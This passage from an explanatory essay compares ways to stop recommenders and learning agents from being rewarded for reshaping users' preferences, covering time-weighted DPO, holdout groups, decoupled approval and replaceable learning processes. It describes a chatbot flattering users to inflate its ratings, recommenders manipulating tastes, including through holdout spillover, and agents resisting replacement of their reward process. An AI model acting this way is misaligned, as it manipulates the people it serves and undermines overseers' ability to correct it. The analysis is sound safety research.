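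The records also miss people who leave. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a media outlet's inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers, and its recommender then seems to improve because the remaining readers like what it recommends.

Some researchers have tried to remove this feedback statistically. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) explains how a recommender can wrongly infer that two people have the same preferences because its own recommendations affected which items they rated. It proposes estimating what effect a recommendation would have if someone imposed it from outside. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover people's intrinsic preferences from a single snapshot of a site's ratings, under certain assumptions about how recommendations had affected those ratings.

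These corrections help when the system has influenced which items people rate, but they help less when it has changed what people like. A viewer who has come to love celebrity clips will rate them highly no matter how the system chose them.

### Giving recent evidence more weight

Instead of discarding old records at each refresh, a company could discount them, as Son and colleagues do. Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. If someone preferred answer a to answer b at time t, that comparison adds this much to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

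−γ^(T−t−1) × log σ(h), where h = τ × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]

Here π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer a, π₀(a) is the same probability for a reference model, and τ sets the scale. The function σ turns h into the predicted chance that the person prefers a. T is the current time step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast old comparisons lose weight. At γ = 0.95, a comparison counts about half as much as one made 14 steps later. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

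Son and colleagues proved a limit on the method's regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one by present preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features the policy uses, B is the total distance that preferences moved while people were making the comparisons, and n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences stay still. So if B stays the same, halving the limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for unchanging preferences.

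The result gives little information about preferences that never settle. Each time step supplies a limited number of comparisons, so n grows with the length of the record. If preferences drift steadily, B grows at the same rate, so the limit rises as data accumulate. The proof also assumes that the designer knows an upper bound on B, has data from every period and uses a simple class of policies.

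In a small synthetic test, preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the record, changed gradually during the second and stayed fixed again for the last. The method predicted more than 80% of new preferences correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Son and colleagues derived the formula γ = 1 − √(B/dT), which gives about 0.94 for this test.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on comparisons whose labels changed over 100 time steps:

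| How the researchers changed the preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| From survey answers in the US to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil, gradually | Over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO |
| From one automatic judge to another, suddenly | Up to about 20 points better than methods that ignore dates, when the switch was recent and reversed most labels |
| From rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, gradually | More than 10 points better than ordinary DPO |
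| No change | About the same as ordinary DPO |

Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. In some tests, the researchers set γ using the date of the switch, which a company wouldn't normally know.

The researchers imposed all of this drift from outside, so the model being trained could not cause it. A recommender on a real platform might. Suppose a company has 90 weeks of records in which a viewer clicked on 40% of documentaries and 10% of clips. The recommender then gives the viewer a taste for clips, and the viewer starts clicking on 80% of them. If all weeks count equally, the estimated click rate for clips takes 68 weeks to overtake the rate for documentaries. With γ = 0.9, it takes 6 weeks.

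Those figures would be the same if a friend had changed the viewer's taste. Time-weighting therefore speeds up the response to both real and manufactured changes, so a recommender that steers the viewer gets its reward sooner. Son and colleagues mention that the weights could centre on another date, so that comparisons made before or after it count for less. A designer who distrusts everything since launch could choose the day before launch, but that would nearly freeze the evidence again.

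### Evidence from people the system has not reached

A company can also look for new preferences among people its system hasn't influenced. It might keep a holdout group that never receives the system's recommendations, and learn from that group's choices how tastes are changing for reasons other than its recommendations. Or it might randomise exposure by showing everyone a few items chosen by chance.

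Completely random recommendations don't depend on anyone's past ratings, so *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* treats them as free of feedback. They lower quality somewhat, since most random items won't suit the viewer. They also measure only the viewer's current tastes, which the recommender may already have changed. Someone who came to like clips because of the recommender will click on randomly chosen clips too.

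Twitter's control group is one real example, and *Constructive Alignment* cites two large experiments on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 people, altering which posts appeared in users' feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In the other, randomly chosen users gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

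Both experiments detected a platform's influence, but neither provides a reliable record of what people want. The first measured expressed emotion, which is very different from a preference. The people in the second had already been using Facebook, which may have shaped what they wanted.

Holdout groups are also affected by spillover, because their members know people who use the system. Suppose a recommender raises its users' liking for clips by 10 points, and conversation with those users raises the holdout group's liking by 4. Comparing the two groups would put the recommender's influence at 6 points, and a model trained on the holdout group would include that group's 4-point rise as if it were natural. If the recommender's score depends on that model and the recommender is trained across refreshes of the model, it can raise its score by influencing the holdout group through their friends.

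Assigning whole towns to one group or the other reduces spillover, but people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample is usually multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the company needs about 11 times as many people as it would if it assigned them individually.

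A company already needs about 9,300 people in each group, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in documentary clicks from 40% to 38% at the conventional 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point fall takes about four times as many. A company that wants separate estimates for teenagers, parents and pensioners needs samples this large for each.

Meanwhile, the holdout group shrinks. If a fifth of its members leave or start using the system each year, about a third remain after five years, and those who stay may be unusual. Existing users can't replace the lost members, so replacements must be newcomers, and fewer newcomers will have avoided all similar systems as those systems spread.

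### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In ordinary training, the person rates what the agent has just done, so an action that corrupts the rating improves its own score. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 to avoid this. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the agent takes one action, and the person gives feedback on a different action drawn separately from the same policy.

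Suppose a chatbot answers honestly half the time and flatters the user the other half. With a clear head, the user would rate honesty at 1 and flattery at 0, but being flattered makes them add 5 to their next rating.

| What the person rates | Average rating for honesty | Average rating for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The answer they received | 1 | 5 |
| An answer drawn separately | 3.5 | 2.5 |

With separate draws, the person has just been flattered half the time, whichever answer they are rating. Both ratings therefore rise by 2.5 on average, and the honest answer still rates higher by 1. The chatbot can still flatter people into generous ratings, but this no longer favors the flattering answer.

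This works because the flattered person adds the same amount to every rating. A change of taste affects some ratings more than others. Suppose that seeing one clip raises the viewer's approval of clips from 0.1 to 0.8 and leaves their approval of documentaries at 0.4. If the recommender serves clips a fraction p of the time, the average approval of clips is 0.1 + 0.7p. Above p = 3/7, or about 43%, clips score better than documentaries, so training favours them. Training doesn't reward the recommender for changing the viewer's taste, but it still uses the ratings that the changed taste produces.

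Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a remedy for reward tampering, and it seems better suited to that than to protecting people's tastes. It is also hard to use, because people must judge actions they didn't experience. A video platform, for example, has no clicks on videos it never showed. The random additions to people's ratings also make the feedback noisier, so training needs more feedback.

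### Letting people replace the learning process

Any of these designs could be a mistake, so people need to be able to change how the system learns. An agent that expects such a change might resist it, just as some agents protect their reward functions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two ideas to prevent this. The agent learns its reward function through an uninfluenceable process, such as asking what the user would have said under a default policy. It also plans as if nobody will ever replace that process, scoring all its plans by the reward function it expects the current process to produce, even for times when people may have installed a different one. Replacing the process then doesn't change the score the agent is planning for, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a replacement.

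This would help the owner of the delivery robot that ignores shouts because its default policy is to stay in its dock. Shouting still has no effect in the combined design, but the owner can switch the robot to a process that always returns its current reward function, then correct that function directly without the robot resisting.

Until someone intervenes, the agent can still plan for several things its user might want. But it doesn't plan for a new learning process, so it may do something that makes the new process less useful. It also has no reason to protect the current process from accidents or unauthorized changes. As with simpler agents that ignore changes to their reward functions, the argument depends on the assumption that the process affects the world only through the agent's actions.

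The people in charge are a weaker point because the agent's ordinary behaviour may lead them to keep the present process, even though the agent gains nothing by persuading them to. For example, a viewer who has grown to love what the recommender shows will see nothing to fix. Everitt and colleagues discuss the combination in only one paragraph, and describe practical algorithms for their designs as an important next step.

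### Limiting how far preferences may move

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 proposal by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to govern how. The system keeps learning from its users and tries to improve their well-being, but may only use policies that meet certain conditions:

- The system doesn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
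- The person, looking back at the end, doesn't regret what happened too much.
- The person's preferences stay close enough to those they would have had under a baseline policy.
- Factual errors that affect the person's preferences don't grow, on average.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open.

The regret condition uses the person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as any test based on later approval. Bob would pass it because he ends up a contented conspiracy theorist. The factual-error condition might protect him, if someone can establish which of his beliefs are false. It would not protect the documentary viewer, who can acquire a taste for clips without believing anything false.

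Much therefore depends on the limit on influence. If Δ(t) is the distance between the person's expected preferences at time t and the baseline, the proposal requires

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a total budget for influence. Because the sum counts the distance again at every step, a lasting change keeps using up the budget after the person has stopped changing. Suppose a reading tutor raises the chance that a teenager will pick up a novel by 0.05 above the baseline, and the effect lasts. A budget of 5 runs out after 100 steps. To stay within the budget for longer, the tutor would have to push that chance back toward the baseline.

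Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the starting point. If δ is 0.2, the system may move someone by 0.2 in a single step and then no further. A rule that measured change from one step to the next would better match their stated aim and would stop counting earlier progress against the tutor. However, it would also let a system move people a long way through many small steps.

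The framework usefully separates the algorithm's choices from the interface that designers build around it. If viewers drift towards clips because the next video plays automatically, retraining the recommender may not help. Kanwal and Tran also want requirements to rise with a system's influence, so a tool that people use briefly would need less oversight than a companion that remembers them for years.

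They report no experiments and don't specify how large the limits should be or how to measure distance between preferences. Carroll and colleagues came close to testing one part of the idea in 2022, with simulations in which a recommender gave up some engagement to respect users' initial and natural preferences. But that recommender had no fixed budget, and its users were simulated. For real users, a company would have to estimate the baseline, perhaps from a holdout group, with all the problems that involves.

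### How the designs compare

| Design | Manipulation | Responsiveness | Data needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic relearning | Steering goes unrewarded only if training counts nothing beyond the next refresh | Changes wait for the next refresh | Records from ordinary use |
| Time-weighted learning | No protection, and recent influence counts for more | Fast, depending on γ | Dated comparisons from every period |
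| Holdout group | Good protection, weakened by spillover | Good while the group stays large and typical | Thousands of people who go without the system |
| Random exposure | Corrects for what the system chose to show, but not for acquired tastes | Good | Some poor recommendations for everyone |
| Decoupled approval | Corrupting the ratings brings no credit, but acquired tastes still count | Good | Explicit judgements of actions people didn't experience |
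| Replaceable learning process | No incentive to block or cause a replacement, under the stated assumptions | Depends on people noticing that something is wrong | Whatever the current process needs, plus supervision |
| Limits on influence | Caps harmful and welcome influence alike | Unrestricted within the limits | Estimates of people's preferences and of a baseline |
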